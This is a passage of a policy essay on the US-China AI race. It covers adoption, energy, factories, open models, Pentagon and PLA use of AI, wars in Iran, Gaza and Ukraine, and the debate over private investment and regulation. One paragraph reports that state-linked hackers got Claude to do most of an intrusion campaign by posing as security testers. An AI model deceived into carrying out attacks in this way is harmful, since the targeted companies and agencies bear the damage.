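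A gap in adoption can also last longer than a gap in models. In seven months, the second country will have a model as good as today's best. But if the first country adds five percentage points of users a year, it will need five years to reach 45 per cent.

This arithmetic fails for tasks that only the newest model can do. If the newest model can break a code and an older one can't, it doesn't matter how many people have the older one. Wide use matters less to a spy agency, which needs only one team to succeed, than to an economy, whose gains are the sum of millions of small ones.

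### The American and Chinese economies

The United States has better models, and a larger share of its people use AI, but China has more electricity and far more factories that could use AI. The figures in the table come from the two countries' energy agencies, the International Federation of Robotics, CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, and Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

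| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity added, 2025 | 53 gigawatts | about 540 gigawatts |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | 34,000 | 295,000 |
| People of working age using AI, late 2025 | 58 million | 150 million |
| Investment by the largest cloud companies, 2025 | at least $350 billion | under $40 billion |
| Visits to the most popular chatbot, December 2025 | 5.7 billion (ChatGPT) | 451 million (DeepSeek) |

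The investment figures are less certain than they look. Luong notes that Bank of America put Chinese spending in 2025 at $98 billion, more than twice the estimate in the table.

#### Electricity

In 2025 China added about ten times as much generating capacity as all American data centres could draw at full power. More than half of it was solar, which produces nothing at night, so the difference is smaller when measured in electricity rather than capacity. But China uses about two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, and its consumption grew by 5 per cent in 2025.

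Cheap electricity doesn't save an AI company much. An H100 chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs roughly $1,000 a year, while the equipment costs perhaps $8,000 a year if it lasts five years. Halving the price of electricity would cut the total cost by about 6 per cent. Several Chinese provinces have offered discounts that large, according to Luong, but their data centres were running at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity.

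The amount of electricity available matters more than its price. American companies can buy chips faster than they can connect new data centres to the grid, while Chinese companies have electricity but too few good chips. For now the shortage of chips is a tighter limit than the shortage of electricity. China's electricity supply will become a bigger advantage if it learns to make enough chips, because it could then run large numbers of them even if they are inefficient.

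#### Factories

China installed 8.6 times as many industrial robots as the United States in 2024. Its manufacturing output is less than twice as large, so it installed about five times as many robots for each dollar of output. Most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and use little or no advanced AI, but the number installed shows that Chinese manufacturers are willing to automate, which should make it easier for them to introduce AI later.

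China is also ahead in making humanoid robots, which could eventually do a wider range of jobs. Chan told Congress that the Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 in 2025. He thinks American companies are leaders in self-driving cars and in the AI models that control robots, but that they may struggle to manufacture on China's scale.

#### Business use

It is much harder to say which country's businesses use AI more. CSIS cites a McKinsey survey in which the share of organisations using AI in Greater China rose from 19 to 56 per cent. According to The Next Web (2026), 88 per cent of organisations worldwide reported using AI in Stanford's AI Index. The US Census Bureau, which surveys firms of every size, found that about 18 per cent of American firms were using AI at the end of 2025.

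These surveys differ mostly in their respondents and in what they count as use. A bank with one chatbot and a bank that has rebuilt its lending around AI may give the same answer. The trend is a little clearer. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* reports that business use of generative AI grew most in China and Europe in 2025.

#### Chinese models abroad

Chinese companies give away models that American companies would sell, and many developers use them. Hugging Face is the main website for sharing open models. Chinese models overtook American ones there in total downloads in August 2025, according to Luong, and made up seven of the ten most downloaded models that November and December. By the end of the year, developers had published more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service because it is fast and cheap.

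Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, has said that his rough estimate that 80 per cent of American start-ups build on Chinese models covers only those that use open models, which are a minority. Luong repeats this popular figure as a share of all American start-ups, which exaggerates the trend.

American companies still dominate the finished products. Luong cites a RAND estimate that American models received 93 per cent of visits to chatbot websites worldwide in August 2025. Chan adds that American developers earn far more from their models. Neither downloads nor visits measure use well, because an automated system may download the same model many times, and visit counts exclude models that companies run on their own computers.

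It is unclear how much power China gains from this. A Brazilian company that runs Qwen on its own servers sends Alibaba neither money nor data, and Beijing can't switch the model off. Luong worries that developers will come to depend on future Chinese models and on technical standards set in China. She also warns of built-in censorship and security flaws. The more immediate effect may be commercial, because free models limit what American companies can charge and so reduce the income that pays for their next models.

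### Open models and factories: the "two loops"

Luong argues more broadly that open models and manufacturing strengthen each other in China. She describes two loops. In the first, a company publishes a model, other developers adapt and improve it, and the company and its rivals learn from their work. In the second, factories use AI and collect data about how machines and products behave. Developers use the data to make better models, which factories can then use for more jobs.

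Small models connect the two loops. A factory that uses cameras to check parts for scratches doesn't need a highly capable model. It can take a small open model, train it further on pictures from its own production line and run it on a cheap chip beside the machine. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who estimate that small models cost 10 to 30 times less to run than the largest ones. Export controls do little to prevent factories from using small models this way, because doing so doesn't require the most advanced chips.

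The first loop clearly exists, since Chinese laboratories build on one another's published models. But American factories can download Qwen as easily as Chinese ones can, and American developers can also study it, so the advantage is not exclusively Chinese.

Luong has less evidence for the second loop. Her main example is a factory in Guangdong that used high-definition cameras and AI to inspect its products. The system cut equipment repairs by 20 per cent and saved about $140,000 a year, which helps the factory but is far from a national advantage. The loop can work on a large scale only if data from one factory improves the models that others use. Pictures of scratched phone cases probably won't help train a model to inspect car doors, and companies have good reasons to keep production data from their competitors. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in 2025 that China's high-quality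 data was "fragmented and scattered".

Beijing is trying to make data easier to share and sell. It has set up a national data agency and lets companies list data as an asset in their accounts. The second loop looks most plausible in robotics. Robot makers need recordings of physical movement, which they can't collect from the internet, and some Chinese companies already publish theirs. If shared recordings make robots much better, China's larger number of factories will become an advantage in AI. This is a reasonable forecast, but no one has measured the effect yet.

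### From a contract to a weapon

An army faces more obstacles to using AI than a factory does. It has to buy a model, clear it for secure networks, supply it with data, connect it to weapons and command systems, train people to use it, and decide what the model may do on its own.

Buying models is now the quickest step, at least on paper. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. He wanted the military to have suppliers' newest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). A board meets monthly to waive internal rules that cause delays. It can't waive laws, and Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, points out that Congress put binding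 requirements into the 2026 defence act.

Security clearance takes longer. On 9 February 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial AI tools (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that staff could use it from 31 August, after months of security testing. The 203-day wait was almost seven times the new target and about as long as the American lead over China.

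After those 203 days, ChatGPT was available only on networks for sensitive but unclassified information, where staff can use it for planning, logistics and paperwork, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Officials also plan to put frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks of the portal's users. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that they are also testing AI agents that complete some of the security paperwork.

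Problems with data have held back the Pentagon's use of AI for years. A model can't plan deliveries of spare parts if each base records its stock in a different format. Hegseth's strategy for speeding up AI was the Pentagon's third in four years. In it, he told the services to meet a four-year-old goal of making their data centrally available, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026).

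The Pentagon's most successful attempt to connect AI to operations is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built. Project Maven began in 2017 as an experiment in finding objects in drone footage. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes the present system as a layer on top of satellite images, other sensor data and reports of troop positions. It helps officers choose a target, compares the available weapons and presents a commander with options. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

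That experiment took about nine years to become a system used across the armed forces. Engineers added Anthropic's Claude much faster, because the rest of Maven already existed. Claude let officers question the system in ordinary language. Removing a model can be harder than adding one. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over limits on military use, he gave them six months. Unnamed sources said the Pentagon had come to depend heavily on the system, according to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026).

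Military doctrine, the principles that guide how armed forces fight, changes slowly. The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and did not revise it until 2023. The directive requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026, Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to give the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and to order annual reviews after that.

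### The Pentagon in 2026

The 2021 commission wanted the American armed forces ready for AI by 2025. A year after that deadline, many of their personnel use AI, but there is much less evidence of results. The Pentagon had about 80,000 generative AI users in early 2025 and 1.5 million by May 2026, according to *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026).

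In September a senior official said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used GenAI.mil, and that about 500,000, or roughly one in six, used AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher user count from another official. The 1.7 million figure may have been out of date, since the Pentagon had already given it in the summer.

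Far fewer people use AI to direct operations. Maven has more than 100,000 users, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Other AI users mostly write documents, search for information and do other office work. Using AI for this work can make a large organisation more efficient, but it won't by itself change the balance of power in the Pacific.

Computing power is becoming a constraint on the Pentagon too. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said at the September conference that "we don't have the capacity" to put AI into everything. He wants the armed services to choose smaller models where they are good enough. Luong describes the same approach in Chinese factories.

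The Pentagon has done less well with AI-equipped hardware. In August 2023 it announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous drones and vessels within two years. By the deadline the armed services had received hundreds, according to press reports. Some of the drones proved unreliable or too expensive, and the services struggled to find software that could control systems from different manufacturers together.

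### The Chinese military

Xi Jinping wants the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to prepare for "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI supports everything from logistics to command. China publishes no equivalent of the Pentagon's user figures, so outsiders rely mainly on purchasing notices, patents, research papers and weapons displays. These are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what its units can do.

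China's military, the PLA, buys AI from a wide range of suppliers. Cole McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected more than 2,800 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms companies and research institutes were prominent among the winners, but many smaller private companies won contracts too. The PLA therefore has access to much of China's civilian AI industry.

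Open-weight models make it easier for Chinese military researchers to experiment. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at institutions linked to the PLA had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama for military intelligence work. A year later Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek. By then the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's model and could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour.

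Reuters also reported a claim by researchers at Xi'an Technological University that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. They estimated that human planners would need 48 hours. The experiment used simulated battles, and the system's speed is not evidence that its assessments were right. There is no public evidence that the PLA uses an equivalent of Maven across its forces.

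Sam Bresnick, also at Georgetown, read dozens of journal articles by Chinese officers and defence scholars for a 2024 study. The officers and scholars complained of poor data, weak testing and networks that an enemy could disrupt, and they doubted that commanders could trust AI systems in combat. American officers have similar complaints, but they can collect data from recent wars, whereas China last fought a major war in 1979.

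Politics may slow the PLA as well. Xi has removed many senior officers for corruption or disloyalty, including the commanders of its missile force, and in January 2026 he placed its top general, Zhang Youxia, under investigation. Officers who fear for their careers may be reluctant to report that an expensive new system doesn't work. But a centralised army can order every unit to adopt the same system, and China can build drones in far greater numbers than the United States. Nobody outside China can say with confidence whether these advantages outweigh the effects of the purges.

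### AI in recent wars

The United States made its largest use of AI in combat so far in the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Before the attack, the AI systems Maven and Claude had listed hundreds of possible targets with their coordinates and ranked them by importance. One source told the Washington Post that planning that used to take weeks now happened almost in real time.

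The war has not ended in a clear American victory. Nearly nine months after it began, Iran was attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and number of strikes with success. The targeting system helped the United States hit its chosen targets, but it couldn't predict whether hitting them would make Iran give in.

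Speed also makes mistakes more dangerous, because officers have less time to check each target. A deadly strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab led to questions about AI targeting. In Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, a Ukrainian drone developer called it a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This expert's opinion doesn't establish that AI caused the strike.

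*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of Maven in Somalia and found that harm to civilians rose after its introduction, and no evidence that AI had reduced it. Trump had also relaxed the rules for air strikes there in 2017, and the number of strikes increased, so Maven may not have caused the rise. But the study weakens the common claim that AI makes strikes more precise and therefore safer for civilians.

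Israel's war in Gaza raised the same problem with older technology. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Its sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts checked every target.

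#### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, AI has been most useful in the last few hundred metres of a drone's flight. Russian and Ukrainian forces jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often just before the drone reaches its target. A small AI model on board can recognise the target and steer the drone the rest of the way.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that this kind of guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An army would need fewer than two drones per hit on average, instead of five to ten. The estimate comes largely from people in the Ukrainian drone industry, and results vary with the weather and the target, but even half that improvement would save many drones.

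None of this requires a frontier model. The software runs on cheap chips small enough to fit in a drone. Russia has almost no large AI data centres, yet Ukrainian military intelligence has found Russian drones that pick their own targets using Nvidia chips sold for ordinary robots. Both armies keep changing their jamming and software, sometimes within weeks. Success depends on how quickly soldiers can report problems to engineers and get new drones back, and a seven-month lead in chatbots does little to help either side with that.

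### What a lead of months is worth

It is tempting to say that a seven-month lead is worthless if an army takes three years to field a system. That doesn't follow, because the rival needs time to field its own system too. The lead that counts in a war is

lead in service = lead in models + rival's fielding time − leader's fielding time

If the leader's models are seven months ahead and both countries take 36 months to put a new model into service, the leader fields each generation of AI seven months earlier. If the rival takes 30 months, the lead shrinks to one month, and if it takes 28, the rival fields its system a month before the leader. Military programmes often run more than a year late, so delays on either side can easily exceed the seven-month lead in models.

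The formula also shows how much the Pentagon could gain from its own reforms. If it had cleared ChatGPT in 30 days instead of 203, its staff would have had the model almost six months sooner, which is nearly as long as the whole American lead. One product on an unclassified network is weak evidence for a general rule, but it suggests that faster testing and better data could help the armed forces about as much as a new generation of models. They would benefit only if the testing still caught dangerous faults.

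A lead in models helps least with ships, aircraft and missiles, which take years to design and build. It helps more with a system such as Maven, where engineers can replace one model with another once the connections exist. Even there, a better model helps only if it improves decisions that matter, and the Iran war shows that faster targeting may not improve them.

Hacking is the clearest example of how a lead in AI can give an immediate advantage. Attackers can use a better model the day it is ready, without new weapons or changes in military doctrine. Defenders may need years to repair their systems, as with the encryption weaknesses found in 2026.

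A country can use a leading model for hacking without owning it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. The hackers tricked the model by pretending to be security testers, and it did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. They broke into only a few of the targets. But while they had access, they could use an American model without waiting for Chinese models to catch up, so an American lead in cyber operations lasts only as long as American companies can keep hostile users out.

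## How private competition is supposed to produce national strength

Private companies own most of what gives the United States its AI lead, from the best models to the data centres that run them. Many Americans think private ownership is also why the country is ahead. They believe a free private sector develops technology faster than any government programme could, which makes the whole country stronger.

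Advocates of private competition usually call a private sector free when private owners control the companies, new firms can easily enter the market, regulation is light, and founders with a promising plan can raise money from investors.

### From start-ups to state power

The best-known version of the argument is *The Little Tech Agenda*, by the venture capitalists Andreessen and Horowitz (2024). They call start-ups the "vanguard" of American technology, from Edison and Ford to SpaceX. They describe American power as a loop in which technology strengthens the economy and the armed forces, economic growth pays for both technology and defence, and the armed forces keep the country safe enough to go on inventing.

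A 2026 report, American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, applies similar reasoning to AI. It calls the private sector America's competitive advantage because companies can develop, sell and expand new ideas so quickly. Together the two documents imply a mechanism with four steps:

1. Many companies try different approaches, since nobody knows in advance which will work.
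2. Investors put more money into the promising ones.
3. The successful companies make profits, which pay for more chips and research.
4. The state collects taxes, buys from better suppliers and gains influence in countries that rely on American technology.

Andreessen and Horowitz see big companies as a danger, because a dominant company can lobby for rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. But American Global Strategies wants competition law to act against big companies only when they abuse their size, arguing that training the best models takes enormous resources. It also wants narrower export controls and a pause of five to ten years on conflicting state AI laws.

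Both sets of authors have commercial interests in these policies. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, a16z, invests in AI start-ups, and American Global Strategies sells advice to companies. In *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, Karpf (2024) argues that a16z's politics simply follow its investments, and notes that the firm had put nearly $50 million into political committees. He may be right about the motive, but a16z's argument could still be correct.

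### Money, companies and models

The usual evidence for the argument is the amount of private investment in American AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, about 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones. Investors funded 1,953 new AI companies in the United States and 161 in China. American organisations also released 50 notable models, compared with China's 30.

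Stanford HAI warns that the Chinese investment figure leaves out state money. Chinese government "guidance funds", which are meant to earn a return and serve official priorities, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is more than the $131.8 billion that private investors put into Chinese AI between 2013 and 2025. The state money averaged about $8 billion a year. Adding that to the 2025 figure would lower the ratio of US to Chinese investment from 23 to about 14, though the funds may now be spending more than their average.

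The ratio of American to Chinese AI investment also depends on the source. OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026), which covers only venture capital and not state money, reports $194 billion for American AI companies and $13.9 billion for Chinese ones, a ratio of 14 to one.

Neither source includes what established technology companies spend on their own data centres, which is now the larger sum. In *Examining China’s AI Financing*, Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and puts China's build-out at 15 to 20 per cent of the American level. The American build-out is therefore five to seven times as large as China's. The gap may be smaller still, because Rhodium surveyed listed companies, which excludes ByteDance. In May ByteDance was discussing capital spending of up to $70 billion for the year, according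 to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion*.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| Venture capital in AI, 2025 (OECD) | $194 billion | $13.9 billion | 14 |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 1,953 | 161 | 12 |
| Private AI investment, 2013 to 2025 (Stanford HAI) | $757.3 billion | $131.8 billion | 6 |
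| AI infrastructure spending, 2026 (Rhodium Group) | $700 to $930 billion | $139 billion | 5 to 7 |
| Notable models, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 50 | 30 | 1.7 |

The American advantage over China is largest in money and smallest in models. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) says China has almost caught up while spending 23 times less. The count of notable models is weak evidence, because researchers at Epoch AI use their judgement to choose which models to include. But China's seven-month lag in test scores also raises doubt about how much of a lead the extra money buys.

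Advocates reasonably reply that a follower can learn from the leader's work, so it should need less money to stay close than the leader needs to stay ahead. They also point out that American companies spend much of their money on serving customers, which earns revenue but doesn't raise their models' test scores. In making either argument, advocates accept that the investment figures alone don't show how much stronger the United States is.

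### China's labs compete too

The first step of the argument, that many companies try different approaches, also applies to China. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai are private companies that compete fiercely, above all on price. When DeepSeek released a cheap new model in September 2026, the shares of MiniMax and Z.ai fell. The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* describes a popular chart with a "DeepSeek death zone" for companies that can neither outperform nor undercut DeepSeek.

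Advocates reply that these companies are less free than they look. American Global Strategies says that Beijing directs private innovation from the top down and protects intellectual property poorly. Some of the companies do take state money. According to HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*, Zhipu, now Z.ai, raised more than 1 billion yuan in March 2025 from investors that included a fund backed by the city of Hangzhou. When DeepSeek first took outside money, in June 2026, most investors had to accept a five-year lock-up and no voting rights. The one exception was the state's AI fund, which invested directly and kept its votes, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*.

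But DeepSeek had released R1 almost a year and a half before the state fund bought its stake. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had paid for the work with money from his own hedge fund. So a Chinese company developed R1 through the kind of private risk-taking that Andreessen and Horowitz admire.

American Global Strategies also concedes that Chinese industries are "paradoxically very lightly regulated", which it counts among China's advantages. If so, China has private ownership, many competitors and fairly light regulation, at least in the industries that matter here. Competition may well explain why both countries are far ahead of everyone else, but it doesn't explain why the United States is ahead of China. Access to capital and chips is a better explanation, because the two countries differ most in those.

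### Where the money comes from

Chinese AI companies have much more trouble raising money than American ones. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". Revenue from Chinese AI labs covers less than 8 per cent of what the big Chinese technology companies are spending on AI infrastructure this year. Logan Wright, who co-wrote a Rhodium study, expects a lack of finance to be "probably more decisive" than a lack of chips in the long run, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026).

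Fundraising figures are the best evidence for the advocates' claim about open capital markets. By the middle of 2026, OpenAI had raised $181.9 billion in venture capital and Anthropic $124.3 billion, according to the *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor*. DeepSeek's October round, one of the largest in Chinese history, raised about $15 billion.

But China's capital markets are becoming more useful to its labs. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot each raised at least a billion dollars in the second quarter of 2026, while the American share of the world's start-up funding fell from 83 per cent to about two-thirds in a single quarter. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, and American companies still dominate. They had received 88 per cent of all funding for AI start-ups by about the end of July, according to figures cited in El Español's *Estados Unidos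 acapara casi el 90% de la financiación mundial* (2026). But Chinese start-ups had already raised more than in the whole of 2025.

The third step, in which profits pay for more compute, only partly describes the United States. Large American technology companies raised a net $233 billion from bonds in the first seven months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to World Journal's *中美科技巨頭AI投資風格大不同 中企主要投向硬體*. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on investors. Much of the American build-out therefore depends on expected future profits. ByteDance fits this step more closely, since it plans to cover much of its spending from the roughly $50 billion it earned in 2025.

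Advocates can reasonably answer that deep capital markets exist to fund spending ahead of profits. A government would struggle to justify spending this much before seeing results. But if revenue disappoints investors, American spending could fall much faster than a state programme's would, reducing the money available for the next generation of models.

### How many bets?

Investors are also spreading their money less widely than the theory suggests. In 2025, 0.05 per cent of American venture deals accounted for half of the total deal value, according to PitchBook and NVCA's *Q4 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Together they took 46 per cent of the world's venture investment in AI, while the number of AI deals fell by 21 per cent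 from a year earlier.

The record funding totals mean little for most founders. The National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026) notes that 27 companies took about a third of all venture capital in the third quarter, and that start-ups raising money in 2027 will need more than a compelling idea.

Computing power and model development are concentrated in a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest cloud companies raised their share of the world's AI compute from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Google produced 31 of the 50 notable American models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

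Andreessen and Horowitz would reply that concentration shows why the government should protect small companies from big ones, while American Global Strategies would reply that the big companies are the reason America is winning. Recent history gives some support to each. OpenAI and Anthropic were start-ups that overtook much larger companies, but they did it with money and computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) claims that all the recent cutting-edge AI products came from start-ups, which overlooks both Google's own models and the help start-ups got from big companies.

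Other AI companies still raised $268 billion in those nine months, more than global private investment in AI in 2024, although the two figures come from different databases. New companies can therefore still find money, but they are more likely to use it to build products on existing models than to train a rival to Claude or GPT. The United States has thousands of competitors in AI applications but only a handful at the frontier, so its lead in models depends on relatively few companies.

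### What the state gets back

The fourth step, from company success to state power, has the least direct evidence. The government's clearest gain is better suppliers. The armed forces and intelligence agencies now use models the government didn't have to develop, although some suppliers may not agree to its terms.

Tax revenue is less certain. AI companies' staff and shareholders pay tax, but a company borrowing to build data centres may have little profit to tax for years. The advocates also want to keep taxes low. American Global Strategies asks for "competitive tax policies", and Andreessen and Horowitz oppose taxing gains that investors haven't yet cashed in. Lower taxes may encourage investment, but they reduce the state's share of the returns.

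American influence abroad is clearest in chips. In 2024, the United States accounted for 19.2 per cent of world demand for semiconductors, while American companies held 50.4 per cent of the world market, according to America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*. American Global Strategies hopes for something similar in AI, since foreign governments that build on American chips and models will also tend to adopt American technical standards.

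Turning those sales into power is hard. A country that depends on American chips has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington, but Washington can exert direct pressure only by threatening to withhold them. American Global Strategies says that export controls on general-purpose AI may have "outlived their usefulness". A year earlier, its chairman, Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Trump, argued in *Export Controls Aren't Enough to Beat China's AI* (2025) that Washington could not rely on the controls alone. Yet the shortage of chips is one of the main reasons Chinese labs trail, and it exists partly because the government stopped private companies from selling to willing customers. In this case, less economic freedom has probably extended the American lead.

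### Public research

The technology behind American AI companies also owes much to public money. In the late 1970s, the US Air Force funded the project at the University of Massachusetts where Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton began developing modern reinforcement learning, which AI companies now use to train their best models. The current boom in neural networks began in 2012 at the University of Toronto, where Canadian public funds had supported Geoffrey Hinton's work through years when few companies were interested in it.

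Andreessen's own career began at a federally funded supercomputing centre in Illinois, where as a student he helped write Mosaic, the first widely popular web browser. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite the centre as a model for a new public institute that would give start-ups and researchers computing power and data.

Advocates of private competition accept that public research matters. Andreessen and Horowitz list long-term government investment in science among the sources of American success, alongside universities and capital markets. They claim that start-ups turn the science into products. This is a good argument for private competition, because published research is available to every country. Canada paid for much of Hinton's work, but American companies made most of the money from it.

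The reply leaves out the people whom public research trains. A student who learns to build neural networks on a government grant often takes a job at a nearby company, and that benefit is much harder for other countries to copy than a published paper. The benefit also takes years to appear, so a government could cut research today without visibly harming this year's models.

Public money is now a small part of AI funding. The US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI grants and contracts between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI. In 2024 it spent roughly $5.9 billion, while private investors put in about $110 billion. The health department and the National Science Foundation awarded most of the grants, and the Pentagon paid for most of the contracts. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI counted worldwide in 2025, and universities working alone produced one.

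### The commission's doubts about markets

The 2021 commission thought this balance was dangerous. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* warned that "a passive national approach" that relied too heavily on the private sector would not win the competition with China. Several commissioners worked for big technology companies, so they were not hostile to business. But Schmidt and Work wrote that this was no time for "abstract criticism of industrial policy", and compared the spending they wanted to Eisenhower's spending on interstate highways.

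The commission gave several reasons for distrusting the market. Companies were drawing professors out of universities, and big technology firms had bought 90 per cent of Silicon Valley's AI start-ups between 2013 and 2018. Commercial priorities were also concentrating research on one approach, machine learning, and particularly on methods that need a lot of computing power.

Later events have weakened the last objection. Companies' narrow focus on large neural networks produced ChatGPT and nearly every important model since. A government that had spread its money evenly across different kinds of AI research would probably have made slower progress. Private investors have also supplied far more money than the commission recommended the government spend on AI research, and federal spending has stayed far below that recommendation.

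NSCAI was more convincing about work that companies have little reason to do on their own. Companies won't clean up the Pentagon's data unless the government pays them to, and NSCAI warned against assuming that commercial inventions would become useful government systems on their own. Companies also had little reason to keep chip production in the United States. Each American chip designer could save money by using the same Taiwanese manufacturer, but together their decisions left the country dependent on Taiwan. The government then had to offer subsidies to bring some production home.

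### Has regulation slowed American labs?

American Global Strategies calls overregulation a major disadvantage for American AI. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's R1 showed what happens when a country neglects competitiveness. They want the government to punish harmful uses of AI under existing law and leave model development alone.

AI regulation appears to have significantly delayed few, if any, frontier models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government, but they didn't need its permission to release anything. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Since then the federal government has reduced its demands on developers, and the American lead has stayed at around seven months. This makes it unlikely that federal AI rules were holding American labs back by much, though the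 lead might have shrunk without deregulation.

State laws are now the advocates' main concern. State legislatures passed a record number of AI bills in 2025, Stanford HAI reports. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that July, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws that it considered too burdensome. California has been among the most active states, yet companies there received $218 billion of private AI investment in 2025, over three-quarters of the national total. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but it didn't take effect until January 2026, after that money was invested. The investment figure therefore shows only that the prospect of regulation didn't deter investors.

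Ramaswamy and colleagues have a better argument about small companies, some of which employ no lawyers. Suppose that complying with a law costs any company $500,000. According to figures Kommersant cites, the average AI funding round in 2026 was $91.3 million, so compliance would use up about half of one per cent of it. The median round for start-ups of all kinds was $3.4 million, and compliance would use up about 15 per cent of that. This is a good reason to exempt small companies, as SB 53 does by applying its main requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

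The advocates like to cite Europe as a warning against regulation, but most of Europe's weakness in AI must have other causes, such as smaller capital markets and fewer large technology companies. Andreessen and Horowitz call the European Union "regulation-crazed", and private AI investment in Europe grew by only 7 per cent in 2025, while American investment grew by 160 per cent. However, Britain left the EU before the AI Act was passed, and had no comparable law of its own. If the Act were the main problem, Britain should have done far better than its neighbours. Private AI investment in 2025 came to about $85 a person in Britain, $64 in France, $46 in Germany and $840 in the United States. Lighter rules may have helped Britain a little, but it was still far behind the United States.

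Chinese labs have kept pace with American ones despite facing more intrusive rules. Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to register public chatbots with the authorities and show that the answers meet political requirements.

The advocates' case is much stronger on construction than on AI laws. American companies often wait years for permission to build power stations and transmission lines, or to connect a data centre to the grid. American Global Strategies blames slow permitting for the shortage of electricity. Faster permits would solve only part of the problem, because local opposition to data centres and shortages of equipment such as transformers and gas turbines also cause delays. But electricity already limits how quickly American companies can start using new chips, and no AI law has yet had as large an effect.

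## Where company interests and national interests differ

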